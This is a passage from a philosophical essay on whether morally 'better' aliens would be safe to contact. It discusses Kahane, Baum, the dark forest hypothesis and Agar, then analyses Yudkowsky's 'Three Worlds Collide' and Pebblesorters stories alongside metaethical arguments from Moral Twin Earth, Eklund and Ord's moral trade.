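A small calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that 90 out of 100 civilisations are good and 10 are indifferent to others. Only 1 per cent of the good ones travel to other stars, but half of the indifferent ones do. On average, 0.9 good civilisations and 5 indifferent ones travel, so the share of visitors who are indifferent is

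5 / (5 + 0.9) ≈ 85%.

Someone could be right that nearly all advanced civilisations are good and still be wrong to trust the one at the door. The result depends heavily on how rarely the good ones travel:

| Share of good civilisations that travel | Good visitors | Indifferent visitors | Share of visitors that are indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 5 | 85% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 5 | 53% |
| 10% | 9 | 5 | 36% |
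| 50% | 45 | 5 | 10% |

If more than about 5.6 per cent of the good civilisations travel, most visitors are good. Kahane says only that beings much better than us might not find space exploration worthwhile. But they might travel to rescue others from plagues or tyrants, or out of curiosity, which is compatible with being good.

The civilisations that send messages may also differ from those that visit. Suppose good civilisations outnumber indifferent ones nine to one. If half of the good ones broadcast advice and only a tenth of the indifferent ones do, good broadcasters outnumber indifferent ones 45 to 1. We could then reasonably trust a message more than a visit. This does little to reassure people who want to send messages, because they can't choose who hears them. For example, a pacifist received Ye's first signal, but his government received her reply.

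### Better, but horrifying or beyond morality

Kahane also considers the possibility that morally better aliens do travel, but that their morality allows or even requires them to treat us in ways we would find horrific. He points out that equal rights for women and for gay people once seemed horrific to most humans, and still do to many. If the aliens were right, people who hide from them on Hawking's advice would be selfishly shirking their duty.

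Kahane's examples need some care because the people most horrified by equal rights were often those who stood to lose a privilege, while the people who gained were glad. If aliens forced us to stop farming animals, we might be like those who lost a privilege, and our horror would be weak evidence that the aliens were wrong. If they killed us all for a purpose we couldn't understand, we would be the victims, and victims' objections usually deserve more weight. Such objections aren't always decisive, since a murderer may object sincerely to prison, but we would want a better reason to dismiss ours than that the aliens were very advanced.

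The last possibility Kahane considers is that aliens have no morality at all. The physicist Paul Davies had suggested that a message to them should concentrate on Einstein and leave out Bach, because physics is probably the same everywhere, whereas music may appeal only to creatures with our ears and history. Kahane asks why Davies didn't recommend sending Kant's *Groundwork* as well. If morality is as local as music, aliens who destroyed the Earth would be outside morality altogether, and it would be a mistake to call them cruel or wicked in the way slavers were.

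Which of these was true would matter to anyone who had time to negotiate. Wicked beings may be ashamed when somebody points out what they are doing, and good beings who thought our destruction justified might listen to an argument that it wasn't. With beings outside morality, we could only offer them something they wanted or threaten them with something they feared.

### Selfish and impartial aliens

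Baum and colleagues divide aliens by what they value for its own sake. Selfish aliens, in their sense, value only their own lives, happiness or knowledge. Universalist aliens value these things equally wherever they occur, so a happy human counts for as much as an equally happy alien. (A selfish civilisation may contain very unselfish individuals, since the selfishness is towards other civilisations. The Houyhnhnms would qualify.)

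Selfish aliens might eat us, enslave us, convert us to their religion or sell us their products. Even a civilisation that managed its resources sustainably could expand as fast as sustainability allowed and use up the Earth in the process.

Universalist aliens could still threaten us, even though they aren't biased against us. Among humans, universalists usually favour peace, because war makes nearly everyone unhappier. But humans all need roughly the same things, while aliens may differ from us in how much happiness they can produce from the same materials. Suppose the Earth supports 8 billion humans, and the aliens could use it to support 80 billion of their own kind, each as happy as a human. If they count every life equally and want as much happiness as possible, they will prefer the 80 billion aliens, just as they would prefer 80 billion humans to 8 billion of themselves.

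Baum (2010), in *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter*, draws some strange conclusions from this reasoning. One civilisation might sacrifice itself for the other, and both might race to be the first to commit suicide if each believed that the other would make better use of whatever it left behind. Baum also points out that we might meet a version of the philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster, which philosophers usually discuss as a fantasy. This creature gets so much more pleasure out of everything than we do that a strict utilitarian would have to feed us to it.

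The danger comes from combining impartiality with the aim of producing as much value as possible, and impartial beings need not have that aim. They might hold, as Kant did, that every rational being has a dignity that nobody may trade away, which would protect humans as much as aliens. Even beings who cared a lot about total happiness might deny that creating new happy people makes up for killing existing ones. Few humans would let a couple kill their child to have ten others. So universalist aliens would threaten us only if they accepted a particular, disputed theory, but their goodness doesn't guarantee that they would reject it, and the theory might be true.

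### Striking first

Aliens could also attack because they were afraid of us. In the second book of Liu's trilogy, *The Dark Forest*, an astronomer named Luo Ji compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters, each of whom shoots whatever he meets. City Journal sets out his assumptions:

- Every civilisation's first need is to survive.
- Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter stays the same.
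- Civilisations too far apart to talk in real time can't overcome their suspicion of each other.
- A weak civilisation can suddenly become a strong one.

Two sides can distrust each other even if neither is wicked. You may be peaceful and believe that I am too, but you can't be sure I think you are peaceful. By the time my answer reaches you, I may also have changed my mind or built a fleet.

City Journal calls all four assumptions "inarguably correct", which is too generous, since some old civilisations may have stopped growing. *Too Damned Quiet?* points out that an attack is hard to hide, so a civilisation that attacks another may attract other attackers. But it also suggests that even a timid civilisation might silence a noisy neighbour to keep dangerous strangers from noticing the area.

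Whether good aliens would fire on mere suspicion depends on what they count. Imagine that an alien civilisation has just discovered us and could destroy us at no risk to itself. If it leaves us alone, there is a probability *p* that we will one day destroy *n* other civilisations. An impartial civilisation that wants as few civilisations as possible to perish will strike only if

*p* × *n* > 1,

because striking destroys one civilisation for certain. If only the observer is in danger, *n* is 1 and the condition can never hold, so it will spare us however nervous it is. A selfish civilisation would strike even if *p* were tiny, since our deaths would cost it nothing. Here impartiality protects us.

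The protection disappears if we look like a danger to many others. If 200 civilisations are at risk, a 1 per cent probability that we would destroy them is enough, because the expected loss is 0.01 × 200 = 2 civilisations, which is more than the loss of ours alone. Baum and colleagues describe a similar case. Aliens who value civilisations for their own sake would ordinarily want ours to survive. But if they saw how fast humans were expanding and how many species had died out as a result, they might destroy us early, before we became hard to stop. They could already be able to see our effect on the Earth's atmosphere. Baum and colleagues therefore advise against sending aliens a record of our carbon dioxide emissions, and also against denying the emissions, since the aliens might catch us in a lie.

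In *The Three-Body Problem*, the officials who set up Ye's base hoped that somebody "truly neutral" might one day say whether humans were the heroes or the villains of history. They seem not to have considered what a neutral judge might do after deciding that we were the villains.

### Agar's warning

Nicholas Agar bases his objection to creating post-persons on how we treat animals. He worries more about their moral status than about how reliably they would follow their moral reasoning. Many people think it permissible to kill mice in medical experiments that may save human lives, on the grounds that humans have a higher moral status. If post-persons stood as far above us as we stand above mice, they might be equally justified in sacrificing us for one another, and they could do so without being cruel or mistaken. Agar concludes that we shouldn't create such beings. If he is right, we should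 also hesitate to invite them from elsewhere.

Thomas Douglas, a philosopher who works on moral enhancement, has replied that the benefits of post-persons might outweigh the harms or compensate us for them. Post-persons might cure a thousand human diseases for every human they used. This may be good for humanity as a whole, although the humans they used would probably want a say in the decision.

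One could also reply that status only permits a being to do certain things, and that its character determines whether it does them. Some of the people who think hardest about ethics refuse to eat meat or experiment on mice, although the law allows both. Morally better aliens might likewise decline to use their privileges. This is a reasonable hope as long as sacrificing us is permissible but not required. If it were morally required, perhaps because it would save a great many post-persons, a morally flawless alien would do it, though an ordinarily decent one might shrink from it.

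Other philosophers deny that post-persons would have a higher moral status than us. Allen Buchanan treats being a person as a threshold, so everyone above it has the same basic status, however much cleverer or better some may be. Eric Schwitzgebel also doubts that they would have higher standing, since we don't let brilliant people experiment on dull ones.

Buchanan's threshold view is probably the best reply to Agar, but it protects only beings above the threshold. Humans have so far decided where the threshold is, and they have put it where it suits them, just below humans. Baum asks whether people who think our superiority entitles us to eat other species would accept the same argument from superior aliens who wanted to eat us. Those aliens might agree with Buchanan that there is a threshold but put it just above us.

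## Baby-eating and pain-abolishing aliens in "Three Worlds Collide"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, published the story "Three Worlds Collide" online in eight parts from 30 January 2009. In it, humans meet two alien species, and each of the three species finds something monstrous in the others. Yudkowsky says in the preface, *Three Worlds Collide (0/8)*, that he wrote the story partly "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics", the attempt to explain moral language without appealing to anything outside the natural world. The novelist Peter Watts compared it to a story that Swift might have written if he had known game theory.

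### The Babyeaters

In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human starship goes to look at an exploded star and finds an alien ship there. The aliens send over an enormous archive of their writings and a short message. The ship's computer translates part of the message as saying that the humans have not kicked the aliens, and therefore eat babies. A day later, the crew understand what this means. Each alien parent may spawn a hundred children, and when the children are old enough to talk, the adults eat all but about one in a hundred. The children run away, protest and scream as the adults eat them. The eating is a sacrifice because the parents love their children.

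The ship's psychologist works out how this might have evolved. The aliens' ancestors farmed crystals for food and kept the whole tribe's children in one pen, but never had enough crystal for all of them. No parent gained by having fewer. Suppose that ten parents put 100 children each into the pen, and that the tribe can raise ten. Each parent can expect one survivor. A parent who puts in 200 instead can expect

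10 × 200 / 1,100 ≈ 1.8.

So the pen stayed overcrowded. The tribe did better if it killed most of the children early and fed the rest properly, and it treated parents who spared their own children as traitors. Honour, friendship and loyalty to the tribe later grew out of the same emotions. The Babyeaters' word for "good" literally means eating children, and their symbol for "wrong" is also their symbol for mercy. They later became able to limit births to one but chose not to.

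They have some virtues that humans would recognise. They have fought no wars since they adopted the scientific method, which taught them that a large group of people who are wrong have probably made a reasonable mistake and need not die for it. (In their last war, those who accepted the method killed everyone who didn't, and they still execute individual heretics.)

The Babyeaters also write science fiction. In some of it, wise and benevolent old aliens explain that no species can become intelligent and cooperative without eating babies, and that any species that managed it would destroy itself in wars. So the Babyeaters have thought of the survival filter, and they expect it to leave a galaxy full of baby-eating species. In rarer stories, explorers have to exterminate monsters who hate art, breed like bacteria and don't eat their children.

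### The Superhappies

Then a third ship arrives, far more advanced than the other two. Its crew are aliens the humans call the Superhappies, who feel no pain and for whom conversation and sex are the same thing. They find it unacceptable for anyone to suffer.

| | Their view of the Babyeaters | Their view of the humans | Their view of the Superhappies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Parents who make the noblest of sacrifices | Probably the monsters of their own fiction | Strangers whose terms they refuse |
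| Humans | Loving parents who do something unbearable | Imperfect, but worth preserving | Kind or terrifying, depending on whom you ask |
| Superhappies | The most urgent case for help | Parents who let their children suffer needlessly | Happy, and willing to change to reach a fair agreement |

The humans' complaint against the Babyeaters closely resembles the Superhappies' complaint against the humans. Human children don't agree to have toothache or to be humiliated at school, and the Superhappies could prevent both. Humans could reply that most of them grow up to be glad of the lives they have had, pain included, but the Babyeaters could give the same reply, since their adults are glad too.

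The Babyeaters' gladness counts for less than ours, because about 99 out of 100 Babyeaters die before anyone can ask them, whereas most human children grow up and can tell us. Even the phrase "Babyeater values" is misleading, since most Babyeaters are children who die objecting to those values. But the reply doesn't fully answer the Superhappies. People can be glad of their childhoods despite the toothache, but a dentist who withheld anaesthetic could not defend himself by pointing out how well his patients turned out.

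### The compromise and the two endings

The Superhappies propose to combine the three species' utility functions, meaning their rankings of everything that might happen by how much they want it. Each species would give something up and receive compensation:

- The Babyeaters would go on eating their children, but the children would become conscious only after the hunt. They could still run away, scream and make simple objections, with nobody inside to suffer.
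- Humans would stop feeling pain and embarrassment.
- The Superhappies would learn to want more complicated pleasures and take up art and humour.
- Humans and Superhappies would also adopt a little of the Babyeaters' morality, and eat offspring of their own that had never been conscious.

Many readers who commented on the fifth chapter, *Three Worlds Decide*, were unimpressed. Some thought that art and jokes were poor compensation for giving up part of human nature. One asked what would happen to the Superhappies if they kept meeting species that all changed them in the same direction. If they split the difference evenly each time, only 1/1,024 of what they originally valued would be left after ten meetings.

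The Babyeaters refuse, and the Superhappies intend to alter them anyway. Akon, the leader of the human crew, accepts for humanity. Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the one he called normal, the Superhappies come to Earth to make the agreed changes.

In the ending Yudkowsky called true, the ship's Confessor stuns Akon with a gun he carries in case a commander goes mad. He knows Akon is sane, but also that Akon would keep his word. The crew flee to the star Huygens, the only link between the aliens and the rest of human space, and give the 15 billion people there three hours and forty-one minutes to leave before they blow it up. The planet's president says this isn't enough time to evacuate even a tenth of the children. The crew die too, and the pilot's last message to humanity is "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

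Yudkowsky told readers that the second ending would count as the true one only if somebody suggested it in the comments before he posted the first, and somebody did. In that ending, the humans ironically act like the Babyeaters. To stay as they are, they sacrifice an enormous number of children for the good of the tribe, and feel that they have done something terrible and noble.

### Are the Superhappies kind?

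The Superhappies are kind by their own standards. They want everyone to be happy, they make an effort for strangers, and they accept changes to themselves that they could easily have refused. Yudkowsky told commenters that he had made them as nice as an alien species could be while remaining irrevocably opposed to human values. He noticed that some readers agreed with the Superhappies.

The fan site All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* explains why so many people preferred the normal ending. The Superhappies have friends, make things and find out about the world. They came to the exploded star out of curiosity, and their science is better than ours. People who refuse a life of pure pleasure usually do so because they want these same things, and they imagine the alternative as a rat pressing a lever that stimulates its brain until it dies. John Stuart Mill thought it better to be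 Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. All The Tropes replies that the Superhappies are more like Archimedes satisfied, and that it is much harder to say why anyone should prefer to be Socrates.

People who prefer the true ending can object that some pain is part of things we value. A widow who could no longer feel grief might think she had lost something of her husband as well, while hardly anybody would think this of a toothache, yet the Superhappies would abolish both. A second objection is that the Superhappies don't ask humans first. A reader of *Three Worlds Decide* suggested that humans could have pain switched off from birth, with the option of turning it on later. This would answer the complaint about children who never consented and leave the choice to adults. If the Superhappies refused, they would be putting their own idea of our good above ours.

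However, humans disagree about what is good for them, even when they know the same facts, as Akon, the pilot and the readers do about the offer. For someone who has been in constant pain for twenty years, the Superhappies may be the kindest beings imaginable. She might reasonably ask why the pilot gets to decide that she should sometimes be unhappy.

### Moral Twin Earth

The crew are less divided about the Babyeaters, but Watts notes in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* that they struggle more than one might expect to say why eating babies is wrong. When a crew member asks whether they could convince the Babyeaters that it is, the Confessor says gently that he doesn't believe it works that way. Part of the difficulty is that the two species may not mean the same thing by "wrong".

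The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons examined this problem in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They adapted it from one by Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet exactly like ours except that its rivers contain a different chemical, XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". If a chemist from Earth says "water is H₂O" and a chemist from Twin Earth says "water is not H₂O", they don't disagree, because each is right about the stuff his own word stands for.

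Some moral realists, notably Richard Boyd, think that moral words work in a similar way. Roughly, "good" stands for whatever property has guided people's use of the word over time, as contact with H₂O has guided our use of "water". Horgan and Timmons object as follows:

1. Suppose that on Earth the property guiding our use of "right" has to do with good consequences.
2. On Twin Earth, people are more prone to guilt and less to sympathy, and the property guiding their use of "right" has to do with obeying certain rules whatever the consequences.
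3. On Boyd's theory, the two words stand for different properties, like the two words "water".
4. So an Earthling who says that it is right to kill one patient to save five, and a Twin Earthling who says that it isn't, don't disagree.
5. But it seems obvious that they do disagree.
6. So Boyd's theory is mistaken about what moral words mean.

If Boyd's theory applied to the Babyeaters, a Babyeater who said "it is good to eat children" and a human who said "it is not good to eat children" would both be saying something true, and they would not be contradicting each other. This seems to miss the point, because they would still be at odds over whether the adult eats the child in its pincers.

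A defender of Boyd can use this last fact. Perhaps the two sides don't disagree about what is true, and only seem to because they want incompatible things. Two people who both say "I will have the last cake" don't contradict each other, though they may fight. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell add that people often argue about how to use a word by using it. Sports fans who dispute whether a racehorse is an athlete may know all the same facts about the horse and still care how the word "athlete" is used. Humans and Babyeaters might likewise be struggling over what should guide everyone's actions. These replies save the theory, but they give up something many realists wanted, the ability to tell the Babyeaters that they had made a mistake.

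### The pebble sorters

Yudkowsky had already described an imaginary species that makes the other reading more attractive. In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, published in August 2008, the Pebblesorters think nothing matters except building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They eat only so that they can go on sorting. They can't say what makes a heap correct, but they have strong intuitions about it, and they approve of heaps of 23 and 29. A leader named Biko once declared a heap of 91 correct, and over the centuries educated people came to feel that he was wrong. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 until a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

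Yudkowsky doesn't explain the pattern, and some of his readers missed it. A heap is correct if its size is a prime number, divisible only by 1 and itself. Biko's heap was incorrect because 91 = 7 × 13. The philosopher's two heaps proved that 1,957 was incorrect too, since 19 × 103 = 1,957. Anyone who knew the pattern could have prevented the war. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which for 1,957 is about 44, so a child could try the primes in order and find that 19 divides it.

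Suppose that a human mathematician lands there. By the Pebblesorters' standard she knows far more than their greatest sages. She can tell them at once which heaps are correct, including many larger than any they have dared to build, and she can explain why. She also doesn't care. She agrees with them that 91 isn't prime, and they have no fact about numbers left to argue over, yet she would not cross the road to scatter a heap of 91. (The story is also a warning to people who build artificial intelligence. The Pebblesorters are sure that any sufficiently clever machine would refuse to build heaps of 8.)

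In other essays from that summer, Yudkowsky argued that our relation to alien moralities is like this. When humans ask what is right, they are asking about certain things, such as life, happiness, freedom and fairness, in roughly the way that Pebblesorters ask about primes. Neither the Pebblesorters nor the Babyeaters have false beliefs about what is right, because they aren't asking about it. The Babyeaters are asking what is most baby-eating. On this view, we can say without relativism that eating children is wrong and would still be wrong if we came to enjoy it, though we shouldn't expect this to persuade the Babyeaters.

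It seems natural to say that we disagree with the people of Moral Twin Earth but not with the Pebblesorters. This may be because the Twin Earthlings care about killing, promises and fairness, as we do, while the Pebblesorters care about nothing we would call morality. The Babyeaters are in between. They feel honour and friendship and love their young, and a human who read their novels would often know whom to sympathise with.

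### Could other concepts rival ours?

The philosopher Matti Eklund turned this into a problem for realists in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He imagines a community that uses a word just as we use "ought", to deliberate, give advice and blame people who ignore it, except that the word applies to different actions. If the Babyeaters have such a word, we can call it "ought-B". Humans then truly say that nobody ought to eat children, while Babyeaters truly say that parents ought-B to eat them.

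Most people then want to ask whether we should really go by our word "ought" or the Babyeaters' counterpart, but this question is hard to state. If "should" is our own word, the answer is trivially that we should go by "ought". A Babyeater who asks in her own language gets the opposite answer just as trivially. We seem to need a third word that belongs to neither side, but somebody could produce a rival to that word too.

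Eklund thinks that a serious realist, whom he calls an ardent realist, wants reality itself to favour some ways of acting over others, which takes more than true moral sentences. Reality doesn't do this if rival concepts are possible and nothing singles out ours. The ardent realist's best hope may be that no rivals are possible, because any word used to settle what to do must stand for the same thing as our "ought", whoever uses it. The Babyeaters and we would then be talking about the same thing, and at least one side would be wrong. Eklund explores this idea but doesn't claim to have shown that it is true. It would explain why the people of Moral Twin Earth seem to disagree with us. It would also mean that the Pebblesorters are badly mistaken about how to live, and that they only happened to focus on primes.

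### Better by our own standard

Someone who says that aliens are better than us may mean that they do better by human standards. Yudkowsky's view leads to this reading, and so does appraiser relativism, on which speakers apply the standard of whoever is judging. Aliens could easily live up to our ideals better than we do, because people fall short of them every day.

The aliens in the story sometimes live up to human values better than the humans do. Most humans admire honesty, generosity and trust. The Babyeaters open the conversation by sending a huge part of their archive, and they leave their ship undefended. The humans reply with a selection that leaves out the science behind any technology less than about a century old. The Superhappies are poor at deception, while the humans escape by arranging for them to hear a plausible lie, and then break an agreement. The Babyeaters have also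 abolished war, which humans have failed to do despite praising peace for thousands of years. If we knew only these facts, most people would rank the humans last of the three species.

Most humans care more about not eating children than about sharing files. Human standards also include an ideal of consent, which the Superhappies ignore. So neither species is better than us overall by most human standards. But this reading still allows for a species that is honest, peaceful, generous and gentle with its young, and that asks before changing anyone's brain. Such aliens would be better than us by our own standard, and we could say so without settling any question in metaethics.

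We could also learn from aliens who don't share our values, because they could show us what follows from those values. The philosopher who stopped the pebble war used two smaller heaps to show his opponents something that followed from the standard they already had. A human who didn't care about pebbles could have done the same. The Superhappies, for example, have a fair point when they ask why humans put up with so much pain that teaches nobody anything.

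The aliens couldn't show us that our most basic ideals were wrong, because on this reading there is no further standard to judge those ideals by. It may be hard to say which ideals are basic, though. Some people think that our real standard is whatever we would endorse if we knew more and thought longer. If so, very clever aliens could know our standard better than we do, and might report that after ten thousand years of reflection we would all side with the Superhappies. But if reflection could lead us to more than one conclusion, they would be describing only one of the possibilities.

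### Better by a standard binding on everyone

Others mean that the aliens do better by a standard that applies to every rational being. If such a standard exists, aliens could surpass us much more dramatically, because they could be right where every human is wrong. The Superhappies might be right that all suffering is intolerable and that our attachment to it is a superstition. Even the Babyeaters might be right that eating babies is good. Few people can take this possibility seriously, but the Babyeaters can't take seriously the idea that eating babies is wrong.

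The meeting ought to make a moral realist less sure of her own morality. Each species is confident and can explain the others' errors, but where their three moralities contradict one another, at most one is correct. Someone with no further reason to favour any of them would give ours a probability of no more than 1/3, or no more than 1/10 if there were ten such species. The realist can answer that she does have a further reason, which is that torturing children is obviously bad. Similarly, a sober man is entitled to think he is fit to drive even though the drunk next to him thinks the same of himself. This is a good answer if she is in the sober man's position, but she has no independent way to check whether she is.

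To teach her the truth, the aliens would have to start from something she already accepts, but the three species agree on little except caring about their young. If Sharon Street is right, even that agreement is poor evidence of a moral truth.

She might also learn the truth and be unmoved by it. The essay *Alienation and meta-ethics* discusses whether what we should do could have no appeal for us at all, even if we understood everything perfectly. Its example is a universe in which we should maximise helium. If aliens who had always got everything else right told us this, we might believe them and still care as little about helium as the mathematician does about pebbles. Many philosophers think that nothing so alien to us could be what we should do. But that view ties what we should do to what appeals to creatures like us, and the Babyeaters could use the same reasoning to dismiss mercy.

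### Better by no standard

A third group thinks that no one, human or alien, is morally better than anyone else, so aliens would have no moral truths to teach us. They could still tell us what a painless life is like, how to limit a population without killing anybody, or how to run a planet without wars. We might come to like these ideas without deciding that we had been wrong before, as someone might learn to enjoy opera.

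Some Pebblesorters, the Heap Relativists, argue like this. They point to the endless quarrels over large heaps and conclude that nothing makes a heap of 91 incorrect, and that people merely used to like such heaps and then stopped. They are wrong, because 91 was always 7 × 13 and so never prime. The sorters had a definite standard all along, even though none of them could state it. So human quarrels about morality don't show that we lack a standard. But the Relativists would have a better argument if they admitted that the standard is primality. They could then ask what makes it correct to care about primes, which arithmetic can't answer.

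Someone who accepts the third answer also has to decide what to do about the children. She can't justify a rescue by saying that humans are better than Babyeaters. She can say that she hates what is happening and intends to stop it, but the Superhappies can say the same about her.

I think the first of the three answers is the most useful for judging aliens, because it is the only one under which we would know where to start. It leaves much undecided, since humans would first have to agree on their own standard.

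### Aliens made to order

Yudkowsky admitted to readers that he had needed aliens who ate babies and had made up their evolutionary history afterwards to fit. A biologist might doubt that history, because a species in which parents fed their own young seems much easier to evolve than one with communal pens and tribal punishment. The story also gives each species one set of values and one spokesman. One reader commenting on *Three Worlds Decide* asked why the species should make the decision, when individuals might want to choose differently. Another agreed with Yudkowsky more after reading the story, but suspected that he had been manipulated rather than persuaded.

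These complaints would be serious if the story were a forecast. As a test of what we mean by "better", it only needs to be coherent, like Moral Twin Earth, which is no more likely to exist than the Babyeaters. Readers still have reason to be suspicious, because Yudkowsky made the humans' choice urgent, gave them one enemy too strong to fight, and made everyone's fate depend on a few people in a room. A different writer could have given the humans a century to think and included an organized opposition among the Superhappies.

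The essay *Alien Axiology* argues that real aliens would have more familiar values. Eyes have evolved independently many times because seeing is useful almost everywhere, and intelligent species should converge on cooperation for the same reason. A species that abuses weaker neighbours risks the same treatment from a stronger one. But cooperation is a means, and species can cooperate well for very different ends. The Babyeaters, for example, have gone without war since they took up science. *Alien Axiology* also includes a counterexample to its own argument, in which aliens with values like ours promise not to harm us and then kill billions of us, because they have calculated that this will let them keep thousands of future promises to others. They agree with us that promises matter, but they try to maximise the number of promises kept rather than keep each one.

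### Trading without agreeing

Perhaps the three species don't need to agree about who is better. In "Moral Trade" (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that people with different moral views can often make a deal that both regard as an improvement. Suppose one person is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for stricter gun laws, and another the same amount to a campaign against them. The gifts would roughly cancel out. If both give the money to a charity for the poor instead, each can think the world is better for it without changing their mind about guns.

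Something similar might work with the Babyeaters. Suppose that each side scores possible changes by its own values, with no deal at 0:

| Change | Babyeaters' score | Humans' score |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeater children become conscious only after the hunt | −2 | +50 |
| Humans hand over their better technology | +3 | −1 |
| Both changes together | +1 | +49 |

Both sides gain from the package, although the Babyeaters consider the first change a small moral loss. Neither side has to know what the other means by "good", and the two columns of scores don't need a common scale. If we multiplied all the Babyeaters' scores by a thousand, the deal would still be good for both.

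Such a trade might fail for several reasons. The Babyeaters may feel that eating a creature that was never aware of anything is no sacrifice. Their score for the first change would then be more like −1,000, and the humans would have nothing valuable enough to offer. Each side also has to trust the other to keep the bargain, or be able to check that it does. Finally, people who know that others will make concessions to improve their behavior may threaten to behave worse.

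The Superhappies' compromise includes compensation for every change, but it isn't a moral trade, because a trade has to leave each side free to refuse and keep what it had. The Babyeaters refuse, and the Superhappies plan to alter them anyway. Akon agrees on humanity's behalf while negotiating with a much stronger power, so his consent is weak evidence that the offer is good.

Even a fair trade would include only those with something to offer. The Babyeaters' children have the most at stake in any bargain, but their parents would negotiate for them.
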